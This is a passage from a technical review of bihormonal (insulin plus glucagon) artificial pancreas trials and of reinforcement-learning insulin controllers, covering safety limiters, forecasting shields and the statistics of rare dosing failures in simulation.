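Most of the recent human evidence concerns one device, the Dutch Inreda AP, which doses both hormones without meal announcements. Healio's *Bihormonal artificial pancreas system improves time in range, reduces hypoglycemia* (2021) covers an early randomized crossover trial in 23 adults, who did better with the device than with ordinary pump therapy. Inreda Diabetic (2024) reports that more than 70 people then used it at home for a year, with their glucose in range about 80% of the time. That trial had no control group (*Bihormonal fully closed-loop system for the treatment of type 1 diabetes*, 2024), so some of the improvement may have come from closer attention during the study.

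The first trial in adolescents, *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, September 2026), compared two weeks on the device with two weeks of usual treatment. The trial enrolled 20 participants and analyzed 15, of whom 11 normally used a hybrid closed-loop system. Median time in range was 74.9% with the device and 61.3% under usual treatment, and every participant exceeded 70% with the device. At night, when there are no meals, time in range was 95.0% with the device and 74.7% under usual treatment.

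Time below range fell from 2.1% to 0.8%, but the change did not meet the trial's stricter threshold for secondary results. The two periods used different glucose sensors because the sensor meant for both gave unreliable readings. Using different sensors could distort the 1.3-point drop in time below range more easily than the 14-point difference in time in range. Inreda Diabetic, which makes the device, is among the authors' affiliations.

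Glucagon should matter most to people whose bodies make none of it. Patients whose pancreas has been surgically removed (total pancreatectomy) lack both insulin and glucagon. Close Concerns' *ADA 2026 Day #3 Highlights* (2026) covers PANORAMA, a crossover trial in which 25 such patients spent three months on a bihormonal device and three months on standard care. Time in range was 81% with the device and 57% with standard care, and time below range was 0.9% and 1.5%, respectively. But 28% of participants stopped using the device, for reasons that included its size and alarms. The European and American diabetes associations, in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, want larger randomized trials in this group. The results don't transfer directly to type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas still makes some glucagon.

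Close Concerns also reports that 44,082 users of the MiniMed 780G, a good insulin-only system, averaged 75% of their time in range and 1.6% below it. The adolescents on the dual-hormone Inreda AP spent about the same time in range and half as much below it, and they did not have to announce meals.

Among systems that need no meal announcements, the advantage of glucagon is harder to judge. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a trial in 35 adults in which fully automated insulin-only control achieved more than 70% time in range over the whole day. Booijink and colleagues discuss an insulin-only system that raised adolescents' time in range from 32.3% to 45.4%. That 13-point gain is close to the 14 points their own participants gained with two hormones. The insulin-only group started with far worse control, which may have left it more room to improve, so glucagon may still have helped, but neither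 trial can show how much.

A Dutch trial called DARE should give a better answer. Inreda Diabetic's *The Inreda AP® for healthcare professionals* reports 240 participants, with 120 using the bihormonal device for a year. The trial compares the device with both the most common treatment and the most advanced technology available, according to CenterWatch's *Dual Hormone Closed Loop in Type 1 Diabetes*, which listed the trial as completed in January 2026.

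### Keeping glucagon usable

Ordinary glucagon breaks down in solution within about a day, so users of the Inreda AP have to replace theirs daily. Booijink and colleagues report that participants disliked this, along with the device's bulk and frequent alarms. The device also needs two sensors and two infusion sets, so skin reactions can occur in more places. Seven of the side effects reported during the training period were skin problems at the glucagon infusion site.

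More stable formulations exist, but turning them into a product has been slow. Beta Bionics, which makes the iLet, once planned a phase III trial with dasiglucagon. It later switched to a glucagon made by Xeris Pharmaceuticals and described a trial in Canada to connect the new formulation with nine earlier trials of older ones (Beta Bionics, 2025). In July 2026, after its latest feasibility trial, the company announced that both the additives in the glucagon and the dosing algorithm needed improvement (Beta Bionics, 2026). It expects the improvements to take less than a year, with more feasibility trials to follow.

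Glucagon can also cause nausea. During the training period, the adolescents reported nausea four times, abdominal pain twice and vomiting once. They reported none of these in the next two weeks, though Booijink and colleagues suspect underreporting. In the year-long adult trial, such symptoms became much less common over time. Vomiting soon after a meal is a safety problem because the insulin bolus keeps working after the food is gone.

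### A controller that relies on its rescue

The adolescents in the Inreda trial used a median of 57.3 units of insulin a day with the device, 23% more than under usual treatment. Booijink and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a controller can safely give more insulin when glucagon can counteract it. But if the glucagon chamber is empty or its tube is blocked, the patient has the larger insulin dose without that protection.

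The liver can also fail to respond to glucagon. The hormone raises blood glucose by drawing on the liver's glycogen, so the same dose does less after a long fast, prolonged exercise or heavy drinking, when hypoglycemia is also especially likely. A learner trained on a simulated liver that never runs short of glycogen would not learn to be more careful at those times.

Zhu and colleagues' design does not discourage reliance on glucagon, because the reward depends only on glucose. A policy that gives too much insulin and then corrects it with glucagon can score as well as one that needed no correction. The learner's input also covers only the past hour, so it doesn't show how much of the daily 1 mg glucagon limit remains. A 70 kg adult could reach that limit in just under four hours of continuous doses, leaving a policy trained with glucagon to run an insulin-only pump for the rest of the day.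 The adolescents in the Inreda trial used a median of 0.55 mg a day, so they could plausibly reach the limit on a bad day.

Designers could add the amount of glucagon remaining to the learner's state, penalize each dose slightly, and make glucagon fail at random during training. They could then block glucagon overnight in simulation and count how many more or fewer low-glucose episodes occur than with a learner that never had it. This test matters more than another comparison of time in range because it shows whether the policy has become dangerous when glucagon is unavailable.

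Zhu and colleagues' results were also measured after training, so they exclude lows during the 30 days of fine-tuning, when an online learner makes the mistakes that glucagon is supposed to correct. To correct those mistakes, it may be wiser to have a separate fixed rule give glucagon when glucose falls too low. The learner would choose only insulin doses, and each rescue would count as a penalty in training. The policy would use less of the extra insulin that improves time in range, but it would learn to avoid doses that lead to rescues.

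## Checking each dose before it is delivered

A separate layer between the learned policy and the pump can inspect each proposed dose, then deliver, reduce or block it. Researchers call this layer a limiter, a filter or a shield. Examples include Zhu and colleagues' rule that suspends basal insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL, and Lim and colleagues' safe actor. In simulation, a shield that forecasts glucose made good policies considerably better, even on patients they had not trained on. It did little for bad policies, and its forecasts can be badly wrong.

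### One dose, four checks

Limiters differ mainly in the information they use. The simplest uses only the current glucose reading. Others also use the insulin still active from past doses, a forecast of glucose under the proposed dose, or an estimate of the policy's uncertainty.

These checks can give different results for the same dose. Suppose virtual adult 1 took 4 units two hours ago and has no food left in the gut. Two units are still active by the straight-line estimate. Glucose is 165 mg/dL, and the policy proposes another unit. Each unit lowers this adult's glucose by 35.7 mg/dL.

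| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend insulin below 80 mg/dL | Glucose is 165 mg/dL | Deliver |
| Allow at most 3.5 units of active insulin | 3 units, with the new dose | Deliver |
| Keep forecast glucose above 80 for half an hour | 143 mg/dL | Deliver |
| Keep forecast glucose above 80 for two hours | 76 mg/dL | Block or reduce |

Once all 3 units have acted, glucose would be about 58 mg/dL. The half-hour forecast doesn't show this danger, because only 0.6 of the 3 units act in that time. Even a check using the two-hour forecast would allow a dose of 0.75 units, which would eventually take glucose to about 67 mg/dL.

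A limit on active insulin would work better here if it depended on current glucose. At 165 mg/dL, this adult's glucose can fall by 85 mg/dL before it reaches 80, and 2.4 units of insulin would produce that fall. Setting the limit this way amounts to making a crude glucose forecast that ignores food.

### Correcting doses from recent readings

*Deep reinforcement learning for Type 1 Diabetes* (Marchetti, Sasso and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest design, which stops insulin when glucose drops below a preset threshold. Its dual-PPO controller kept glucose in range 69.3% of the time in ten virtual adults, compared with 61.7% for a single PPO model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

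Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, combine two safety measures. The first, "proactive guidance", is a reward between 0 and 1 that falls as Clarke risk rises. They halve it outside 70 to 180 mg/dL and set it to zero below 50. The second, "reactive correction", multiplies the policy's dose by a number that depends on the last two glucose readings:

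$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{g_t}{112.5}\left(\frac{g_t}{g_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

The multiplier is zero when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. Zhao and colleagues also reduce insulin at night, multiplying it by 0.8 after 8 p.m. and by 0.6 in the hours before 3 a.m.

During the day, this correction often increases the dose. At a steady 150 mg/dL, the multiplier is 1.33. It would fall below 1 at that level only if glucose had been above 173 mg/dL one simulator step, or three minutes, earlier. The formula also has no term for active insulin, so it would increase the dangerous dose in the example above.

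The results are nevertheless good. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the simulator's 30 patients and tested it for ten days without announcing meals. Median time was 87.5% in range and 0.75% below range. The worst patient spent 2.0% of the time below range, and nobody's glucose fell below 50 mg/dL. A PID controller that received the carbohydrate content of meals had a median time in range of 76.5%, with 2.9% below range. Zhao and colleagues also compare their results with the 72.7% in range that Fox and colleagues published, but that figure comes from tests with different meals.

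It is unclear how much the correction contributed. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the design to measure their effects, but did not run such a test on the correction. This ablation covered only ten changes to the PPO algorithm and used only adolescent 1. Plain PPO failed to converge, and the changes that mattered most were an entropy bonus and a cap on the size of each update.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the policy does not rely solely on the correction, partly because insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast. They suggest that the policy had learned the mealtime. But its only input is the past hour of glucose readings, not the time of day, so the early peak is weak evidence that it anticipated the meal.

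### Choosing doses by forecast

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, object that Zhao and colleagues' correction reacts to glucose changes and can't prevent them. They combine PPO with a form of MPC that learns its model of the patient. The policy proposes doses from the past hour of glucose and insulin, without meal announcements. Its interactions with the patient supply the data to train a second network, which predicts glucose five minutes ahead. Once that network's typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the controller makes each decision in four steps:

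1. It simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next half hour, using each predicted glucose value as the starting point for the next prediction.
2. It discards every sequence in which predicted glucose crosses a safety limit.
3. From the remaining sequences, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward and delivers its first dose. The policy then trains to imitate that choice.
4. If no sequence is safe, it applies a version of Zhao and colleagues' multiplier to the policy's dose.

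Huang and colleagues usually give the safety limit as 54 mg/dL, but in one passage they give 70, with an upper limit of 250. The 15 mg/dL requirement is loose for a forecast only five minutes ahead, since the pediatric forecasting study described earlier had a typical error of about 20 mg/dL at 30 minutes.

The fallback is a more serious weakness. Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL, down from 170 five minutes earlier. At that rate it would reach 30 in half an hour, and the controller might well find every sequence unsafe. During the day, the fallback would then multiply the policy's dose by 1.04, slightly increasing it. Huang and colleagues set the multiplier to zero only below 54 mg/dL, whereas Zhao and colleagues do so below 80.

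They tested PPO with and without the limiter on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, in 100 one-day runs per patient. The comparison treatment, basal-bolus insulin, received announced carbohydrate amounts:

| | Basal-bolus | PPO | PPO with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | | | |
| Time in range | 69.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.95% | 1.43% | 1.62% |
| **Children** | | | |
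| Time in range | 66.5% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 7.95% | 3.51% | 3.21% |

In adults, the limiter increased time in range by reducing high glucose, but time below range rose slightly, which is odd for a safety limiter. The reported shares of time for adults with the limiter add up to only 98.0%, and the missing two percentage points are nearly as large as the gain in time in range. Children spent much less time in range than adults, though they spent less time below range than they did under basal-bolus treatment.

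The limiter may be more useful during learning. Huang and colleagues show that rewards rose faster with it and infer that patients would face fewer dangerous doses, but they do not report the number of low-glucose episodes during training to confirm this. The limiter also can't start until the forecasting network is accurate enough, so it offers no protection at first, when the policy is at its worst.

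*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses conformal calibration, which sets a safety margin based on the errors of past forecasts. For example, if 95% of past forecasts were no more than 18 mg/dL too high, the controller could subtract 18 mg/dL from a new forecast before checking the dose. If the dose fails the check, the controller searches for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives no dose if it finds none. Fixed rules then cap active insulin and late-night doses.

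On virtual adults, this controller averaged 83.8% of time in range and 8.8% below range, compared with 77.6% and 21.8% for PID. The reduction in low glucose is large, but the PID baseline was poor, and 8.8% is more than two hours a day, over twice the clinical limit. Liu and colleagues bypass the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which may partly explain the remaining lows. Glucose is often high and rising after meals, when a controller is especially likely to add a second dose before the first has acted.

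### Testing a shield on unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most informative test of a shield. They first asked whether policies trained under explicit safety constraints stay safe on new patients. All eight of their algorithms aim for the highest reward while keeping a separate cost within a budget $d$:

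$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

The cost $C$ represents dangerous glucose levels and overly frequent treatment. Because the constraint applies to an average over the training environment, it doesn't guarantee anything about a different patient or a single night.

The agent in these tests recommends boluses and meals at five-minute steps but doesn't run a pump, and basal insulin stays fixed. It receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal. In the main tests, the virtual patient follows every recommendation that passes the simulator's checks, which reject a bolus if glucose is below 70 mg/dL or if it comes too soon after the last one. The agent can therefore correct low glucose by recommending a meal.

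Kwon and colleagues give a clinical risk score below 5 and time in range above 80% as examples of safe performance. When results are averaged across type 1 and type 2 diabetes, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, one from each age group. None met either target on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37% time in range on its training patients.

The shield changes the policy's recommendations without retraining it. Its behavior depends on current glucose:

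- Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favors a rescue meal, such as 15 g of carbohydrate, and blocks insulin. This rule doesn't use a forecast.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it pauses forecasting and leaves most of the decision to the policy.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it pairs the policy's most probable boluses with every meal size and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalizes any pair whose forecast goes below 80 mg/dL or above an upper threshold set a little under 180.

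Kwon and colleagues pause forecasting because small amounts of noise in this zone made the shield overreact, often with repeated and unnecessary rescue meals. The test also can't separate good choices from bad ones at 75 mg/dL, because every option starts below the 80 mg/dL threshold and therefore fails. The shield partly compensates for the missing forecasts with fixed rules that discourage large boluses between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

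The 80 mg/dL threshold leaves a 10 mg/dL margin above hypoglycemia. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high with a given probability, an approved action keeps glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with at least that probability. This follows because a forecast minimum of 80, minus an error of at most 10, leaves at least 70.

The condition is hard to meet. The 10 mg/dL margin was chosen as about twice the forecasting model's headline error of 4.4 mg/dL. But on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children, even after the model adapted to each patient's recent data. These averages include forecasts that were too low, which don't affect the guarantee, but the margin is clearly too small for children.

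### What the shield achieved

The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14% is in percentage points, and it comes from type 2 diabetes with a pump. There, the shield added 14.2 points of time in range for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, two of the stronger algorithms. In type 1 diabetes, the gains were 8.1 and 4.7 points. A more detailed breakdown for type 1, with slightly different averages, compares the forecasting shield with a shield made of fixed rules:

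| | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecasting shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO-Lag** | | | |
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| **CPO** | | | |
| Time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Low-glucose events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| High-glucose events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The fixed rules were better at preventing lows but caused many more highs. They force a rescue meal below 70 mg/dL, block boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and force a correction above 250 if less than 2 units of insulin are active. Kwon and colleagues found that these rules can start a cycle in which a correction causes a low and the rescue meal then causes another high.

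The 2-unit limit shows how this can happen. According to the correction factor Fox and colleagues list, 1.9 units of active insulin would lower virtual child 1's glucose by 196 mg/dL. If the child's glucose were 251 mg/dL with no food left to absorb, that insulin would already be enough to lower it to about 55 mg/dL, yet the rule would force another bolus.

The forecasting shield reduced lows by more than half for both policies and avoided this surge in highs. It did not help PCPO, whose time in range in type 1 diabetes stayed at about 35%. One reason is that the shield can only choose among a policy's more probable boluses, and it penalizes unsafe options without banning them. If a policy gave an unsafe option a probability of 99.9%, the weakest penalty Kwon and colleagues considered for their main tests would lower it only to 87%, while the strongest would lower it to 0.03%.

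Kwon and colleagues also let virtual patients ignore some recommendations. For PPO-Lag, averaged over all types of diabetes, the shield's gain fell only from 5.6 points when patients followed all the advice to 5.0 when they followed half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each level of compliance, the researchers reported results for the penalty that gave the highest time in range.

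### Using the policy's own uncertainty

A controller can also become more cautious when the policy is in a situation it has rarely encountered. Researchers call uncertainty from lack of experience epistemic uncertainty, to distinguish it from random variation such as sensor noise.

In a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Insulin Delivery in Type I Diabetes*, Louis, Romero Ugalde and colleagues proposed adding an uncertainty measure to a dosing network without training another model. They trained the network with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and moves toward those that score best. They presented the measure as a way to make the device safer and prepare for clinical trials.

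At least one manufacturer has patented a version of this idea. Diabeloop, which makes the DBLG1 system, holds the patent *Method for determining an uncertainty level of deep reinforcement learning network*, which lists Louis (2024) as the inventor. The method runs "uncertainty certificates" alongside a network that recommends settings for an infusion device. A patent doesn't show that the method works in patients or that the company uses it in a product.

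An uncertainty estimate must be paired with a safe response when uncertainty is high, such as shifting weight from the learner to MPC, as Lv and colleagues do. The estimate can also miss danger in a situation that looks familiar. If a user announces lunch, takes the bolus and then skips the meal, the sensor and pump records look normal at first. The policy may have encountered thousands of similar records, all from times when the user ate the meal.

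### How a limiter can hide or cause mistakes

Good results with a limiter don't show that the policy underneath is good. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the forecasting shield intervened in 28 to 34% of decisions for the seven competent algorithms. If the shield stopped working, more of the policy's mistakes would reach the patient. Forecasting stops, for example, when the recent record is too short, which leaves only the fixed rules. Designers should therefore report how often a limiter intervenes and how the policy performs in simulation without it.

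A limiter can also distort learning if, as with a PID blend, the learner's memory records the proposed dose instead of the delivered one. The policy may then propose ever larger doses and depend more and more on the limiter. Huang and colleagues avoid this by training the policy to imitate the chosen dose, but the policy can also learn the forecasting model's mistakes. Picking the best of 30 forecasts makes such mistakes more likely, because the best forecast may be the most overoptimistic one.

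Kwon and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the shield only after training. That works in a simulator, where a dangerous dose harms nobody. An algorithm that learns while dosing a person would need the shield from the first day.

An unannounced meal makes the glucose forecast too low, so the limiter may withhold insulin the patient needs. An announced meal that the patient skips is more dangerous. For virtual adult 1, skipping a 60 g meal would make the forecast about 216 mg/dL too high once the model had counted all of the food, and the limiter could then approve a full meal bolus for someone who hasn't eaten. A fixed suspension threshold avoids this error because it uses measured glucose, so it is worth keeping as a backup, although it can only stop further insulin.

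## Measuring how often the controller fails

A controller can have a good average risk score and still give a fatal dose once in a few hundred runs. Suppose a virtual patient spends one hour of a ten-day run at 20 mg/dL, where the Magni risk is about 211. That hour is 12 of the run's 2,880 five-minute steps, so it adds only about 0.9 to the average risk. The policy could easily score better than a safer one that keeps glucose slightly high throughout. Researchers therefore have to count failures separately, and Fox and colleagues found that the count depends heavily on which version of a policy they tested and how many times they ran it.

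### Choosing which version to test

Training doesn't improve a policy steadily. For virtual adult 9, performance rose on average at first, but it also dropped sharply several times. If training stops during one of these drops, the final policy may perform poorly.

Fox and colleagues avoided this with their ten-day check after every round, which gave them up to 300 versions per patient to choose from when they trained from scratch. They compared three ways of choosing, and again counted a run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL:

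| Version chosen | Runs ending in catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| The last one | almost half |
| The one with the lowest risk in its ten-day check | nearly a fifth |
| The one with the lowest risk, after excluding versions that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL | 0.07% |

The learning algorithm is the same in every row. Excluding versions with a very low reading cut the failure rate more than 200-fold, probably because an average can hide a brief, deep low. The size of the drop also suggests that most of the dangerous versions failed often, because a version that sent glucose below 30 mg/dL in only one run out of 50 would pass a single ten-day check 98% of the time.

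This selection works in a simulator because failed checks harm nobody. In a person, the only way to learn that a version lets glucose fall below 30 mg/dL would be to let it happen. A controller that keeps learning also has no final version to select, because each update produces a new policy that has not been through the ten-day check. Emerson and colleagues tested the last version of their online baseline for this reason, and they think that choice largely explains its poor results, including failures in 13.3% of runs.

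Designers could freeze a policy once it has passed its checks, but then it would stop adapting. They could also use one group of patients to choose which version of the policy to keep and another group to test it. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) trained policies on 18 virtual patients, used six others to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining six. They never ran the rejected versions on the test patients. Their policies learned offline and then stayed fixed, so the method could show how safe a controller is when a patient first receives it, but not after months of further learning.

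### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Fox and colleagues copied policies from another patient and fine-tuned them. These policies failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, or 0.22%, but none of the failures occurred with the first five test seeds, the random numbers that set meals and sensor noise. With 30 patients and three training attempts for each, those five seeds make up 450 runs, or more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

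That clean record was not especially lucky. At a rate of 0.22%, 450 runs should contain one failure on average, and the chance of seeing none is

$$(1 - 0.00222)^{450} \approx 0.37$$

A team that stopped after 450 runs would have had better than a one-in-three chance of reporting a failure rate of zero.

To find out what a clean record does prove, we can ask how high the true rate $p$ could be before a clean record became implausible. The usual cutoff is a 5% chance:

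$$(1 - p)^{450} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0067$$

Zero failures in 450 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.67%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs.

These rates look small partly because ten days is a short time. A year contains 36.5 such periods, so if the risk stays constant, a rate of 0.22% compounds to

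$$1 - (1 - 0.00222)^{36.5} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8% a year. Since 20 failures is itself a small count, the uncertainty is wide, from roughly 5% to 12% a year.

The same calculation gives the highest yearly rate that a clean record of a given length leaves open:

| Ten-day runs without a failure | Simulated years | Upper limit per run | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 7 | 1.1% | 33% |
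| 450 | 12 | 0.67% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 82 | 0.10% | 3.6% |
| 9,000 | 247 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 110,000 | about 3,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

Emerson and colleagues report failure rates of 0.00% for PID and for three offline learning methods. They trained each method three times per patient and tested each resulting policy in three runs, so each rate comes from 270 runs. A controller that failed as often as Fox and colleagues' transferred policies would get through 270 runs without a failure more than half the time. Fox and colleagues also report no failures in 3,000 runs for the best of three policies trained from scratch, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.6% a year.

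Rare failures also make it hard to tell a safer controller from a more dangerous one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) saved 50 versions of a policy that keeps a simulated human body standing, and tried to find the most reliable by random testing. During the test, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36, although their true failure rates differed.

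### Failures cluster in a few patients

The 8% figure assumes that every patient faces the same risk, which is almost certainly wrong. Adult 9 repeatedly had the highest failure rate across experiments. In the extreme case, if all 20 failures had occurred in one virtual patient, that patient would have failed in 20 of 300 runs, or 6.7% per ten days and about 92% a year. The other 29 patients would have had no failures, so the 8% average would not describe any patient's risk.

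Failures can also cluster in particular policies. The 9,000 runs came from 90 trained policies, each tested 100 times. Testing the same policy another 100 times would give a better estimate of its failure rate but very little information about the policy the next training attempt will produce, which is the one a new patient would receive. The limits in the table treat all runs as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

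Frost and colleagues address this by training each of their methods 50 times. They combine the scores with an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters. This keeps one odd result from distorting a comparison between algorithms, but it also discards the worst runs, which matter most for safety. If five of the 50 runs produced a lethal policy, the interquartile mean would hardly change.

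### What counts as a failure

The virtual patients never eat to treat low blood sugar, so the 8% annual failure rate is not a forecast of deaths. Fox and colleagues call catastrophic failures serious but manageable for this reason. A more useful simulation would have patients respond to alarms during the day and miss some at night, and would report daytime and nighttime failure rates separately.

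The thresholds for failure also differ between papers:

| | Fails if glucose falls below | Fails if glucose rises above | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 5 mg/dL | no limit | 10 days |
| Emerson and colleagues | 10 mg/dL | 1,000 mg/dL | 10 days |
| Frost and colleagues | 10 mg/dL | 600 mg/dL | 2 days |
| Lv and colleagues | 39 mg/dL | 400 mg/dL | 2 days |

Emerson and colleagues count a run in which glucose reaches a low of 8 mg/dL as a failure, but Fox and colleagues do not. Fox and colleagues also set no upper limit on glucose, so their count leaves out Adolescent 2, whose controller learned to give no insulin. In real life, that patient would need urgent treatment.

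Results at the lowest thresholds also depend on the part of a simulation that is hardest to check, since nobody can deliberately take people to 5 or 10 mg/dL to collect data. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) tests changes to dosing software by replaying real patients' records with altered doses. According to the paper, if the new doses differ drastically from the old ones, the replay can't reliably predict the body's defenses in severe hypoglycemia, such as the release of glucose.

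Also counting runs that fall below 54 or 39 mg/dL would help with both problems. Glucose this low is dangerous enough to matter, and it occurs more often than the severe lows, so a test of the same size estimates its rate more precisely. This count can't replace the count of severe lows, though, because one policy might cause many shallow lows while another causes a few deep ones.

### Longer runs and more varied days

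Fox and colleagues saw 20 failures (0.22%) when they tested their transferred policies in ten-day runs, and five (0.05%) when they shortened the runs to three days. They conclude that longer runs have a higher failure rate. That is true per run, but mostly because patients spend more time under the controller. If the daily risk were constant, 20 failures in ten days would correspond to six in three days, close to the five observed, so the result gives no sign that the danger builds up as a run goes on. A failure rate can't be interpreted without the length of the run, and rates per patient-year are easier to compare.

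Long runs are still useful because some errors could take days to build up. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained policies on one-day scenarios and tested them for seven days to check for this. Researchers would need to report the day of each failure to separate the effect of accumulated errors from that of longer exposure. A rising daily failure rate would be a warning that failures could become more frequent over months of use, which no test covers.

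Variety during training also affects the failure rate. Fox and colleagues normally used a new random seed each time the simulator restarted, so the learner kept encountering different meals and sensor noise. When they trained without this variation on seven patients they had found reliably hard to control, the failure rate was 2.05%, compared with 0.15% when the seeds varied. A learner that repeatedly sees the same sequence of meals can fit its doses to that sequence and then dose badly when a meal comes late.

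The failure rate was almost 14 times lower with varied seeds, but adult 9 accounted for much of the failures without them. If all of those failures had been in adult 9, that patient would have failed in about 14% of runs, and the experiment would show little about the other six. Varying the seeds takes no extra effort in a simulator, so there is no reason to skip it. Tests also need seeds that the learner never trained on, as Fox and colleagues' tests had. Otherwise the policy may do well only because it has memorized the test.

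### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Most random tests cover ordinary days. Earlier versions of a policy fail more often than the finished one, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those versions to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then tested the finished policy on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. In the standing task, random testing typically needed 110,000 attempts to find one failure, while their method needed 33. In a simulated driving task, random testing needed 1,000 attempts and their method needed 5.

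A search like this finds failures but exaggerates how common they are. To recover the true rate, Uesato and colleagues give a result less weight the more they over-tested its condition, compared with how often that condition normally occurs:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often condition $x_i$ normally occurs, and $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the test.

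For insulin, a risky condition might be an evening when the patient takes a bolus and then skips the meal. Suppose this happens on 1% of evenings but makes up half of a test of 1,000 evenings. Each risky evening in the test then gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 20 of the 500 risky evenings end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.04% per evening. At that rate, random testing would need 2,500 evenings on average to find a single failure.

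Fox and colleagues' training would supply many early failures to learn from, since more than 17% of runs failed in the first 50 rounds. But the method works well only if early and late versions of the controller fail in similar ways. An untrained controller may overdose at almost any time, while a fine-tuned one may do so only after an unusual meal. Running some random tests alongside the search would guard against this mismatch. The estimate also depends on knowing how often people really skip meals, which can't be learned from a simulator.

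Patient records can be an unreliable substitute for this testing. Frost and colleagues estimated policies' total reward from simulated records, then ran the same policies in the simulator. When they averaged the records over two- or four-hour blocks before making the estimates, as many medical studies do, the estimated rewards were 1.5 to 3 times better than the baseline. In the simulator, the policies only matched the baseline or did worse. Averaging can also hide lows. For example, two hours at 50 mg/dL followed by two at 130 becomes a single reading of 90, which is in range.

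The estimates were fairly accurate when the original timing was left intact, but they were estimates of average reward. A year of records from a competent controller may not contain even one near-fatal blood sugar low from which to estimate how often fatal ones occur.

### A checklist for safety claims

When a paper reports that a controller is safe, these questions help to show how much the claim is worth:

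- Did the researchers test the last version of the policy or pick one from many? If they picked, would the same choice be possible in a person?
- How many patient-years did the test cover? If there were no failures, dividing 3 by that number gives a rough upper limit on the yearly rate.
- How many patients and separately trained policies do the runs come from, and does the paper give failures for each patient?
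- What glucose level counts as a failure, and how often did glucose fall below 54 mg/dL?
- Did the test use meals and sensor noise that the learner had not trained on?
- Could the virtual patients eat to treat a low, including at night?
- Do the results include the period when the controller was still learning?

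## Counting the experience a controller needs

An online controller is most dangerous while it is still learning, which can take years. Emerson and colleagues report that the controller of Fox and colleagues trained for 7,000 simulated days and that of Zhu and colleagues for 1,530. Both totals include days on other patients as well as days on the patient who will wear the device. Training on other patients can be done in a simulator, but the wearer would have to live through the remaining days.

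### Days on source patients and days on the target patient

The table below separates these days and shows who sets the target patient's doses in the meantime. It includes two studies that limit experimentation on the patient. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (Beolet, Adenis and colleagues, 2023) trains a controller on the records of people who already use a commercial system. *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) adjusts only two settings of a conventional controller.

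| | Days on source patients | Days on the target patient | Who sets the target patient's doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, from scratch | none | 6,000 | the learner |
| Fox and colleagues, transfer | 6,000 | 1,000 | the learner |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,500 | 30 | the learner, within fixed limits |
| Emerson and colleagues | none | 208 | PID, with random variation |
| Beolet and colleagues | about 28,000, from 100 people | about 83 | a commercial controller |
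| Kashani and colleagues | none | 119 | MPC, with two settings that change daily |

Training from scratch takes 300 rounds of 20 days, or about 16 years. Transfer cuts the training needed on the target patient to 50 rounds, or 2.7 years.

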